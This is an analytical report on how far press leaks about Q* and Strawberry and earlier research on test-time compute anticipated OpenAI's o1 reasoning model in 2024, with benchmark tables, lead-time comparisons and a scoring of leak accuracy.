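# How much warning existing indicators gave of OpenAI's o1 and the 2024 shift to reasoning models

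## What o1 changed and what a warning would have had to say

OpenAI o1 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one fragment at a time. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, then trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. The company released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Metz (2024) reported the release for Bloomberg that afternoon in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* and gave the model's internal name as "Strawberry". The model scored far higher than OpenAI's earlier models on tests of mathematics, science and programming, and its scores rose as OpenAI used more computing on each question. Other developers later built similar models, now known as reasoning models. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a German news site's account of that year's International AI Safety Report, reports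 that AI improvements increasingly come from this later stage of training, after a model has learned to predict text.

People outside OpenAI had some notice of o1. Journalists had reported leaks about a reasoning project, and researchers had published experiments on using more computation per answer. Judging how good that notice was requires a clear account of what OpenAI did and a fixed standard for what a warning had to contain.

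### How developers make and run a language model

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, splits the life of a language model into pretraining, post-training and deployment. In pretraining, usually the largest stage, developers feed the model a vast amount of text and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment, or token, well. Post-training covers everything they do to it afterwards, which may include fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, some procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Deployment begins when customers start using the finished model, and each run of the model to produce an answer is an inference.

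Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is what the trained model uses when it answers. Until 2024, developers got better models mainly by raising pretraining compute. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it grew roughly a hundredfold at each step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4.

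A model can answer a question directly or write out its working first. Asked for 17 times 24, it can produce 408 at once, or it can write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, and then add the two. This working is a chain of thought, which *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (Wang, 2025) describes as reasoning steps inserted between the question and the answer. Each token of working takes another pass through the model, so a longer chain uses more inference compute. Users were already prompting models to work this way before o1's release in September 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published on the day of the release, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) traced the "think step by step" prompt to a paper of May 2022 and suggested thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of that trick.

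### What OpenAI did differently

OpenAI added training on the chain of thought itself. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the research post published with the release, OpenAI says it used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve how the model uses its chain of thought. According to OpenAI, this taught the model to catch and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and change approach when one wasn't working.

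Some of o1's behavior surprised its developers. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview recorded after the release, Brown recalls long discussions about how to make a model backtrack. The team then let the model think for longer as a baseline, and it began to backtrack without being designed to. Lightman says he had not expected to see this from a language model.

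OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, and it hid the chain of thought from users, showing them a summary written by the model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) records that outside testers could see only the final answer and a count of the hidden tokens, so outsiders had to guess at the scoring procedure. The day after the release, ARC Prize, the organisation behind a well-known puzzle benchmark, guessed in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that OpenAI had checked answers automatically in mathematics and code and had used human labels for looser tasks. A program or second model that judges whether an answer or a step is correct is called a verifier. The Chinese company DeepSeek later published a method of this general type. Stanford (2026) lecture slides note that DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question during reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero,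 and that accuracy and response length rose together during training.

OpenAI's post also contained two small charts, and these did more than the scores to persuade researchers that something had changed. Both plot o1's accuracy on the AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 15-problem paper for the strongest high-school students in the United States. One chart varies the compute OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning. The other varies the compute the model spent on answering. In both, the horizontal axis is logarithmic and the points lie close to a straight line:

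accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

The constant b is the number of percentage points gained with each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI's 2024 charts had no numbers on the horizontal axis, but a version it released in 2025 did, and each chart covers a range of about 100 times. Ord used this to calculate the slopes. A hundredfold increase in answering compute raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%, so b is about 30. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, so b is a little under 17. At that rate, he calculates, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute.

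A straight line on a chart of accuracy against the logarithm of compute is less impressive than it looks. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that equal gains need exponentially growing compute, and that running an ordinary model thousands of times and keeping the best answer produces much the same line. Accuracy also can't pass 100%, so the line has to bend somewhere. The charts are therefore weak evidence that o1 used its compute cleverly, but better evidence that more thinking kept improving its score on this exam over this range.

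### The scores

OpenAI compared GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time; o1-preview, which customers could use that day; and o1, a stronger version still in development. The figures come from the appendix to OpenAI's research post.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
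| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MATH, one attempt | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| MMLU, one attempt | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, on which o1 outscored the experts with PhDs OpenAI had recruited for comparison. MATH is a set of competition problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

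OpenAI gives three AIME figures for GPT-4o. The appendix reports 9.3% for a single attempt, while the main text of the same post reports 12%, or 1.8 problems out of 15, and doesn't explain the difference. In the product announcement of the same day, OpenAI (2024) compares 13% for GPT-4o with 83% for "the reasoning model", and both numbers match the 64-answer row in the appendix. On one attempt each, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and o1 scored 74.4%.

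OpenAI got the 83% by having o1 answer each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer. With a single attempt per problem, o1 scored 74%, and even that used the maximum thinking setting. With 1,000 samples per problem and a learned scoring function (a verifier) to choose among them, it reached 93%, or 13.9 problems out of 15, which would place it among the top 500 students in the country. The trained model was the same in all three cases, and only the amount of computation per problem changed. ARC Prize immediately concluded that no single benchmark score can describe a system that can use a variable amount of computation on each answer. People kept quoting single scores anyway. When OpenAI presented its next model, o3, that December, the chart described in Willison's live notes put o1 at 83.3%, the 64-sample score.

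### A second place to spend money

Until o1, a developer who wanted a more capable model paid once for a larger training run, then served the result to everyone at a fairly low cost per question. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), outside researchers' attempt to work out how to reproduce o1, describes the change as a move from scaling training compute alone to scaling training and inference together. Forethought compares it to managing staff, where an employer can pay for more years of training or give people more time for each task.

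Ord estimates that the first reasoning models needed so little reinforcement learning that their total training cost was about 1.01 times that of the base model. But most of the gain depended on much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in his example, which compares two Anthropic models. The developer pays for that extra length every time someone asks a question, so having more customers doesn't spread the cost.

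On the day of release, Willison found in the technical documentation that OpenAI billed customers for the hidden reasoning tokens, suggested allowing about 25,000 of them for a suitable prompt, and warned that a reply could take several minutes. ARC Prize's run of o1-preview on its 400 public puzzles took 70 hours, against 30 minutes for GPT-4o. In December, *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* offered a mode of o1 that uses more compute to think harder, for $200 a month.

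In exchange, the amount of compute can vary with the difficulty of the task. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times more compute on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question. Pretraining does not allow that, because a model ten times as large needs more compute for every question, including trivial ones. With o1, a model's abilities also no longer depended only on the size of its training run. An outsider could not have learned this by counting training compute.

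### The event to predict

"OpenAI released o1" is too loose a description to test a forecast against. A 2023 prediction that AI would get better at mathematics was right, but it gave almost no warning of o1. The event has four parts, and a warning could have predicted any one of them without predicting the others.

- **Method.** OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model on its own chain of thought, and the result improved with more compute at the time of answering. A prediction that "more inference compute will help" catches half of this.
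- **Developer.** OpenAI did it first, ahead of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the rest.
- **Date.** The release came on 12 September 2024.
- **Size and breadth.** On one attempt per problem, o1 gained 65 points over GPT-4o on the AIME, 27 on GPQA Diamond and 35 on MATH. The gains were large in some fields and slight or absent in others.

Breadth is the easiest of these to get wrong, because the headline figures suggest a large improvement in every area. On GPQA Diamond, with a single attempt per question, o1 scored 92.8% in physics to GPT-4o's 59.5%, but only 69.2% in biology to GPT-4o's 61.6%. OpenAI reported gains in 54 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but its human judges did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some natural-language tasks. On ARC Prize's public puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2% to GPT-4o's 9%, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% in about a tenth of the time.

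Brown said in the Sequoia Capital interview that extra thinking helps when a right answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. It helps with a Sudoku puzzle, for example, but someone who never learned the capital of Bhutan couldn't work it out by thinking for two years. A good forecast of breadth would have been that performance in mathematics and code would jump but performance on essays might not.

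A warning can be measured by its lead time, the number of days between its first public appearance and the event, and by its specificity, how much detail it gives about the four parts. As a hypothetical example, if a newspaper had reported on 12 August 2024 that OpenAI would "soon" release a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, the lead time would be 31 days. The report would be specific about the method and developer and vague about the date, and it would not cover size or breadth. If a columnist had written on 12 September 2023 that AI would eventually get better at mathematics, the lead time would be 366 days, but the warning would have almost no specificity.

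### Day zero

Lead times need a fixed end point, and the natural one is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI outlined the method, published the two curves and the scores, and opened o1-preview to paying customers. There is also a case for December, because the most striking scores, including 74.4% on the AIME, belong to a model that the public could not use until then. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*, reported its arrival in the new subscription on 5 December. *o1*, an entry in the model database of the research institute Epoch AI, gives 17 December, the day OpenAI opened it to software developers.

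This report measures lead times to September, because choosing December would add 84 or 96 days to each one without making any warning better. It would also turn OpenAI's own September post into an almost perfect warning, with the method, developer and scores correct and only the date missing. OpenAI (2024) reported that the version it gave developers in December scored 79.2% on the AIME, 75.7% on GPQA Diamond and 96.4% on MATH, close to what it had announced three months earlier. The September date does make forecasts of the size of the jump harder to judge. A forecaster who had predicted about 45% on the AIME would have been right about the model people could use on the day of the announcement but far too low for the one OpenAI was describing. That forecaster deserves credit for being right about the available model.

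Only documents that outsiders could read before 12 September 2024 count as warning, so an internal memo from 2023 that surfaced in 2025 would not. Later work, such as Ord's reading of the curves, can help establish what o1 was, but it is not evidence of foresight, even if it explains why the release was to be expected. Once the outcome is known, it is easy to pick out the older papers that led towards it and overlook equally serious ones that led elsewhere. Even the people who built o1 do not recall an obvious route to it. Brown told Sequoia Capital that "the actual path to get here was never clear" and that much of the research along the way did not pan out. Akkaya had joined OpenAI's robotics team because she thought robotics was the way forward.

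## Press reports on Q* and Strawberry

The public first heard of the project that became o1 on 22 November 2023, 295 days before the release. OpenAI's directors had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, and he had his job back by the following Tuesday night. A day later, Reuters reported a possible reason for the dismissal. In *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), two anonymous people said that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity.

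The project was called Q*, pronounced "Q-star". Everything Reuters published about the model's abilities came from one of the two people. This person said that Q*, given "vast computing resources", could solve certain mathematical problems, though only at the level of grade-school students, and that the results had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters could not verify these abilities. It had not seen the letter, and the letter's writers did not answer requests for comment.

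The Information, a subscription technology news site, published its own article at about the same time, focused on the model. It reported that Q* could solve mathematical problems it had not seen before. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* summarises the history that The Information also reported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021 to give a language model more time and computing power to produce an answer, in the hope of making new academic discoveries. Two other researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, had built Q* on his work, and a demonstration had been circulating inside the company for weeks.

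GPT-Zero was the best clue that month, because using more compute on each answer is half of the method OpenAI announced the following September. The Reuters phrase about vast computing resources was less helpful, because it could refer to the computing used to train Q* or the computing Q* used to solve a problem. At the time, models improved mainly through larger training runs, so most readers would probably have assumed it meant training. Neither newsroom reported how OpenAI had trained the model or when customers might see it.

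### How the dismissal took over the story

The Reuters article, in the copy carried by Radio New Zealand, opens with the letter, and the sentence about computing is in the sixth paragraph. The eleventh paragraph mentions a team, formed by merging OpenAI's "Code Gen" and "Math Gen" groups, that was working out how to improve the reasoning of existing models, which is close to a description of the work that led to o1. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, published in August 2025 and based partly on interviews with people who built o1, credits the MathGen team with a central part in OpenAI's reasoning models. Few readers in 2023 would have paid attention to a merger of two research groups in an article about a threat to humanity.

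Other outlets reported the possible threat but left out the technical details. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, retold the Reuters story for Fortune the next morning. He explained why people fear that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, a system that can outperform people at most work), might turn on humanity, but omitted the detail about computing resources. TechRadar's *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company* said it now seemed "entirely possible" that OpenAI had solved the superintelligence problem. On 25 November Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk wanted to know what Sutskever had seen that scared him so much.

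The Information tried to calm the reaction the following week. Its reporter Stephanie Palazzolo pointed out that its article had been more cautious than Reuters's, and she quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus, a regular critic of the industry. Marcus had mocked the supposed breakthrough on Twitter, replying to a screenshot in which Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology, claimed that Australia doesn't exist. His joke was a fair criticism of the products of 2023, but it had no bearing on whether a model that spent longer on each answer would do better at maths.

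Within hours, a source disputed the letter, telling The Verge, a technology news site, that the board had never received it. SiliconANGLE (2023) carried OpenAI's statement that Mira Murati, its technology chief, had told employees what the press was reporting without commenting on whether it was accurate. Copies of the Reuters article differ on what Murati told staff. In the text reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Researchers Warned Board of AI Breakthrough Ahead of CEO Ouster*, one of the sources said she told them that a letter had gone to the board. The blog Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* noted that The Verge had one source and Reuters had two, and that a reader could accept either account without believing OpenAI had made a breakthrough in AGI.

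Later evidence goes against the idea that Q* led to Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and that their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The summary deserves some caution because OpenAI published it and its own board commissioned the review. But Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, gave the same reason. Fortune (2024) quoted her in May as saying that the four of them could no longer believe what he told them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later account, lists grievances such as his undisclosed personal ownership of the company's startup fund. This evidence does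 not rule out that someone wrote a letter.

There was better evidence that Q* existed, and the best of it came from Altman. When a reporter from The Verge asked about it after his return, he declined to comment on what he called an "unfortunate leak". The Decoder read this as indirect confirmation, since he could easily have denied an invented story. Altman revealed nothing more in a later interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Futurism's *Star F\*ckers*. A careful reader at the end of 2023 could therefore be fairly sure that OpenAI had a project called Q* related to mathematics, and could discount the rest.

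Journalists kept repeating the claim that the project contributed to Altman's removal. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's most advanced AI model Strawberry to launch earlier than planned* (2024), published six months after the WilmerHale findings and two days before o1 came out, still described it as one of the main reasons.

### July 2024: a name, a stage of training and a score

The next substantial reports came more than seven months later. On 11 July 2024, 63 days before o1's release, Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* described a five-step scale that OpenAI had shown its staff that Tuesday. A company spokesperson said OpenAI considered itself on the first step, chatbots, but "on the cusp" of the second, which it called Reasoners. A Reasoner would solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no access to tools. An anonymous source said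 executives had also demonstrated a research project, built on GPT-4, which they thought showed new, human-like reasoning skills.

The developer had said publicly that something called a reasoner was close. It was also promoting its own prospects, using a scale it meant to show to investors, and it gave outsiders no method, product or test result to check the claim against.

The next day, 62 days before o1's release, Reuters described much of the method in *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'*. The article drew on several anonymous sources and an internal document that its reporters had seen in May. It reported that Strawberry was the new name for Q* and that the project involved a specialised form of post-training. One source compared this to STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", a method that Stanford researchers developed in 2022 in which a model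 creates some of its own training data. Two people said they had watched demonstrations earlier in the year in which Q* answered science and maths questions that no commercial model could answer. Four people who had heard OpenAI's private pitches to developers and others said the company had been signalling that it was about to release technology with much stronger reasoning.

The Reuters report left large gaps. The document described what OpenAI wanted Strawberry to do but not how it worked, and Reuters could not establish the document's date or how close Strawberry was to release. Noah Goodman, the Stanford professor who explained STaR to Reuters, had no link to OpenAI and did not know about the project. Much of the article was about plans for the model to browse the web by itself and carry out what OpenAI called "deep research", with help from a "computer-using agent".

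The Decoder's *OpenAI's Strawberry project reportedly cracks over 90% of tough math contest problems* (2024) reports, in an update of 15 July, that a Reuters source said OpenAI had tested a model that scored above 90% on MATH. Reuters could not confirm that the model was Strawberry. Even so, this was the most specific claim anyone published before the release about the size of the improvement. It came 59 days ahead and was correct. It fits the stronger o1, which scored 94.8%, but not the o1-preview that customers received in September, which scored 85.5%.

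Even a reader who had the right MATH score could have underestimated the improvement. The Decoder gave GPT-4o's score as 76.6%, which made the gain look like about 14 points. In September, OpenAI's comparison put GPT-4o at 60.3%, more than 34 points below o1. MATH was also a poor measure of the change because a model already scoring 76.6% has little room to improve. No score leaked for the harder AIME, where o1's gain was 65 points.

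The July news met a cool reception. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* noted that in the eight months since the rumours around Altman's dismissal, OpenAI had produced only GPT-4o, a version of its chatbot that mixed text and images. It concluded that human reasoning "remains somewhere on the horizon", and complained that "reasoning" might prove as hard to define as AGI. Both points were reasonable at the time, and the hype of November had made the first one easy to make. OpenAI released o1 about two months later.

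### August and September 2024: a product and a date

On 27 August, 16 days before o1's release, The Information reported that OpenAI wanted to launch Strawberry as part of a chatbot, possibly ChatGPT, "as soon as this fall". Two people who had worked on the effort told The Information that the model could solve unfamiliar maths problems, had been trained on programming problems, and could also handle other kinds of question. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Strawberry AI is reportedly the secret sauce behind next-gen Orion*, The Information also reported that Strawberry had solved *Connections*, a New York Times word puzzle, in internal demonstrations, and that it did better on language tasks when it had time to "think".

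The Information reported that Strawberry might not launch that year, and that any chatbot version would be a distillation, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one at lower cost. The larger version's other purpose was to generate training data for Orion, the flagship model OpenAI was preparing to succeed GPT-4.

In a newsletter the same day, The Information reported that Altman's team had demonstrated Strawberry to American national security officials that summer. Its source was one person with direct knowledge of the meetings. If the report is right, some people in the US government had seen the technology work weeks or months before the public did, but they had no way to warn the public. Palazzolo also suggested that Altman had posted a photograph of strawberries earlier in August because the secret was already out.

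The last report came on 10 September, two days before o1's release. Singh (2024), in *OpenAI plans to release 'Strawberry' for ChatGPT in two weeks, Information reports*, summarised The Information's article for Reuters. Two people who had tested Strawberry expected it in ChatGPT within two weeks, as a separate offering that would handle only text. SiliconANGLE added that Strawberry would take 10 to 20 seconds to consider a question, that users could send only a limited number of messages, and that customers who wanted faster answers might pay for a more expensive tier.

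The Decoder's *OpenAI to launch new logic-focused AI model "Strawberry" soon* reports that some testers found Strawberry's answers only slightly better than GPT-4o's and not worth the extra wait. They also complained that the model took too long on simple questions.

All of these reports named OpenAI, so the table sets them against the other parts of the event that a warning could have covered.

| Report | Days left | Method | Release date | Size and breadth |
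|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters and The Information, 22–23 November 2023 | 295–294 | More time and computing per answer | None | Grade-school maths, on unseen problems |
| Bloomberg and Reuters, 11–15 July 2024 | 63–59 | Post-training, with similarities to STaR | None, though OpenAI hinted it was close | Over 90% on MATH, by a model that might be Strawberry |
| The Information, 27 August 2024 | 16 | Extra time to "think"; a distilled model | As soon as autumn, possibly not that year | Maths, programming, some language tasks |
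| Singh and SiliconANGLE, 10 September 2024 | 2 | 10 to 20 seconds of thinking | Within two weeks | Slight gains over GPT-4o, according to some testers |

Press reports became steadily more precise about the release date and product details as the release approached, but journalists had published almost everything they would report about the method by mid-July. The final reports were a worse guide to the size of the improvement than those from July, because a reader who gave weight to the testers' views reported on 10 September would have lowered an estimate that was already too low.

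This is probably because the sources changed. In November 2023 the information came from inside the company, where somebody could know about a research project and its history. By July 2024 OpenAI was pitching to outside developers, and by September it had testers. As the launch approached, more people saw the model, so leaks became more frequent and more reliable about what those people could see. A tester asking ordinary questions could time a reply and notice that the model didn't accept pictures, but couldn't learn how OpenAI had trained it or that its accuracy on hard mathematics kept rising with more compute.

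There were also far fewer independent warnings than articles. Nearly everything in the table came from Reuters, The Information or Bloomberg, and the September coverage at Reuters, SiliconANGLE and The Decoder all came from one article.

### What proved accurate

TechCrunch reported in 2025 that OpenAI had reached a breakthrough in 2023 by combining language models, reinforcement learning and test-time computation. OpenAI first called it Q* and then Strawberry, and it led directly to o1. The Information's earlier report of extra time and computing and Reuters' report of post-training were therefore both correct. The comparison with STaR was partly right, since in both methods a model learns from reasoning that it wrote itself, but OpenAI has never published its algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell how similar the two methods are. Outside commentators guessed that reinforcement learning was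 involved, but Reuters and Bloomberg did not mention it in any of these articles.

The origin of the work is harder to establish. TechCrunch lists Sutskever and Pachocki among the leaders of the larger project that produced o1, which fits The Information's account. But it traces the work mainly to the maths team and doesn't mention GPT-Zero.

The reported launch details were mostly accurate. OpenAI released the model inside ChatGPT, first to paying subscribers, and Fortune (2024) quoted the company that day acknowledging that the model could not yet browse the web or accept uploaded files and images. OpenAI introduced the more expensive tier in December. The reported thinking time was right for easy questions but far too short for hard ones, since OpenAI warned that some replies could take several minutes.

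Much of the July Reuters article was about web research, but the model OpenAI released in September couldn't browse the web. OpenAI launched a browsing agent and a tool named deep research in early 2025, so Reuters had described the company's plans correctly. But anyone who took the article as a preview of the next product would have expected an assistant that browsed the web, not a model that was good at maths olympiad questions. A leaked plan may describe something that a company will release only after several other products.

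It is possible to make a rough count from twelve of the claims. Eight were right:

- the project existed and led to o1;
- the model would get more time and computing per answer;
- the method lay in post-training;
- a model had passed 90% on MATH;
- OpenAI would launch it in ChatGPT;
- it would come by autumn;
- it would come within two weeks of 10 September;
- it would handle only text.

The reports' comparison with STaR and their claim about thinking time were partly right. The claim about web browsing was wrong for this release, and later evidence contradicts the claim that Q* was a cause of Altman's dismissal. The count excludes the claim that Q* might threaten humanity, because nothing that happened in September 2024 could have tested it. Dividing the claims differently might give a different score, such as seven out of ten, but the reports would still do well on the concrete claims.

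### Other leaks about OpenAI

Accurate leaks about one project don't show that leaks about OpenAI were generally reliable, since people remember Q* largely because o1 turned out to be real. A fairer test would include claims about the company's other models from the same two years.

Rumours of AGI gave the least useful warning. In mid-September 2023 an anonymous account called "Jimmy Apples" posted that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally. Altman repeated the claim on Reddit, then edited his message to add that nobody would announce AGI in a Reddit comment. Two months later, The Decoder suggested that the post might have referred to Q*. If so, it was the earliest public sign of o1, almost a year before the model's release, but it was useless because it gave no method, date or task that anyone could check. Similar rumours returned in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that fans had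 read teasers from OpenAI employees as a sign that the company had reached superintelligence, and Altman had to lower expectations.

Leaks about named models are a better test of the reporting. In the autumn of 2023 reporters wrote about Gobi, which OpenAI was reportedly designing from the start to handle images as well as text, and Arrakis, a cheaper model that the company had supposedly abandoned. No product with either name ever appeared. This doesn't show whether the Arrakis story was true, since neither an abandoned model nor an invented one would have been released. Press predictions that GPT-5 would arrive around the middle of 2024 were more than a year early. Orion did exist, and OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but an October 2024 report that it would come out by December was wrong. Windows Central repeated a claim that OpenAI could charge up to $2,000 a month for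 its next models, but OpenAI's most expensive subscription at the end of 2024 was $200 a month.

| Claim | First reported | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has achieved AGI internally | September 2023 | No evidence ever appeared | Wrong |
| Gobi will handle text and images from the start | September 2023 | No model of that name; GPT-4o, in May 2024, fits the description | Undecided |
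| OpenAI has abandoned Arrakis | October 2023 | No model of that name | Undecided |
| GPT-5 will arrive around mid-2024 | March 2024 | OpenAI released it in August 2025 | Wrong |
| Orion will succeed GPT-4 as the flagship | August 2024 | OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 | Right |
| A subscription could cost up to $2,000 a month | September 2024 | The top price that year was $200 | Wrong |
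| Orion will arrive by December 2024 | October 2024 | It arrived about two months late | Wrong |

One report was right, four were wrong and two are undecided. Some of the scoring is strict, because the $2,000 figure was only ever a possibility and Orion missed its date by weeks. If a report counted as right whenever the project it named existed, those on Orion, Gobi and Arrakis would probably pass, and the record would look much better.

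Even taking the strict scores at face value, one success in five says very little about the underlying rate. Suppose every leak has the same chance p of proving right, independently of the others. The usual 95% interval for p runs from the value at which one or more successes in five would happen only 2.5% of the time, up to the value at which one or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.5%

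(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 72%

So the data are compatible both with leaks being almost always wrong and with leaks being usually right. Release dates alone are no more conclusive. Counting the two for Strawberry, leaked dates were correct in two cases out of four, and the interval runs from about 7% to 93%. The two correct dates came from reports published 16 days and 2 days before the launch, while the two wrong ones came from reports published months before the launches they concerned. This fits the idea that a leaked date is more reliable when a product is nearly ready, but four cases can't establish it.

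The calculation also rests on weak assumptions. Leaks are not independent, since several may come from the same employee or newsroom. They differ in kind, and a code name is easier to report correctly than a date. The list includes only leaks that people still remember, and a proper sample isn't possible because there is no record of the forgotten ones.

Someone trying to judge the Strawberry report on 27 August 2024 had even less evidence. Orion was still in development, and the claims about prices and a December launch had not yet appeared. Of the four older claims in the table, two had already failed and two could not be checked.

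## Published experiments on spending more compute per answer

Anyone who doubted the Strawberry leaks in the summer of 2024 could have checked whether the underlying idea was plausible, because researchers had been publishing experiments on it for more than three years. OpenAI's own staff wrote two of the most important papers. Some researchers had a model write many answers and used a second model to choose one. Others wrote programs that made a model explore several lines of reasoning and drop the bad ones. Still others trained a model on its own reasoning, using only the attempts that reached the right answer.

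### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend more compute on a question is to ask it again. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a hard problem, with p = 0.05, this gives:

| Attempts (k) | Chance that at least one is correct |
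|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

A model that answers a question correctly 5% of the time will almost certainly produce the right answer at least once in 100 tries. But only about five of the 100 answers will be right, so picking one at random still gives a 5% chance of success. Taking the most common answer won't help if the model makes one particular mistake more than 5% of the time, and more attempts then make that mistake more likely to win the vote.

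So the gain depends on having a verifier, and with enough attempts, the verifier's error rate limits it. Suppose a verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. From the 100 attempts, it will pass about 4.5 correct answers and 9.5 wrong ones, so an answer drawn at random from those that pass will be right only 32% of the time. Doubling the number of attempts doubles both groups and leaves the figure at 32%. If the verifier passed only 1% of wrong answers, the figure would be 83%.

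### A measurement from board games

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, April 2021), published 41 months before o1, measured how much extra computing at the time of use helped in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves, with a tree search, which looks ahead through the positions those moves could lead to. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards.

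During training, each search covered 64 positions. Jones then tested the finished networks with searches of one to 512 positions, and the same network played much better with a larger search. He also found that training compute and test-time compute could replace each other at a steady rate, which surprised him because he had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to his data that accurately predicted playing strength from test-time compute alone.

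Jones had therefore measured inference scaling in a system that used reinforcement learning. He credited the suggestion to Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's early work on how language models improve with size, so at least one person working on language models had considered the question. But it was hard to know whether the result would carry over to language models. In Hex the rules decide who has won, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every game. Nobody had an equivalent way to judge an essay, or even a maths problem without an answer key.

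### Writing many answers and choosing one

OpenAI tried a version of this with language six months later. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They compared two ways of using GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time. One was to fine-tune it on the training problems and let it answer each new problem once. The other added a verifier:

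1. Fine-tune the model briefly, so that its solutions stay varied.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels from the text of a solution.
4. For a new problem, write 100 solutions and return the one with the highest verifier score.

A model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. The method improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger. It saved compute in training but used more per answer. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so writing 100 solutions with the small model takes about 3.4 times as much compute as writing one with the large model, and about 7 times as much once the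 verifier has read them all.

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the number of solutions, under the heading "Test Time Compute". Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell. They attributed the fall to larger searches eventually finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Accuracy only levelled off in the worked example, but it fell here because they always returned the top-scoring solution, and the top scorer among thousands is more likely to be one that the verifier has scored far too highly.

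*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times the size of GPT-3, to solve 80% of GSM8K. In December 2023 *TinyGSM* reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. A verifier supplied the last 13 points or so. Most of the rest came from better training data, written by a larger OpenAI model, so inference compute doesn't explain the whole gain. But anyone who had forecast progress in grade-school maths from model size alone would have overestimated the size needed by a factor of millions.

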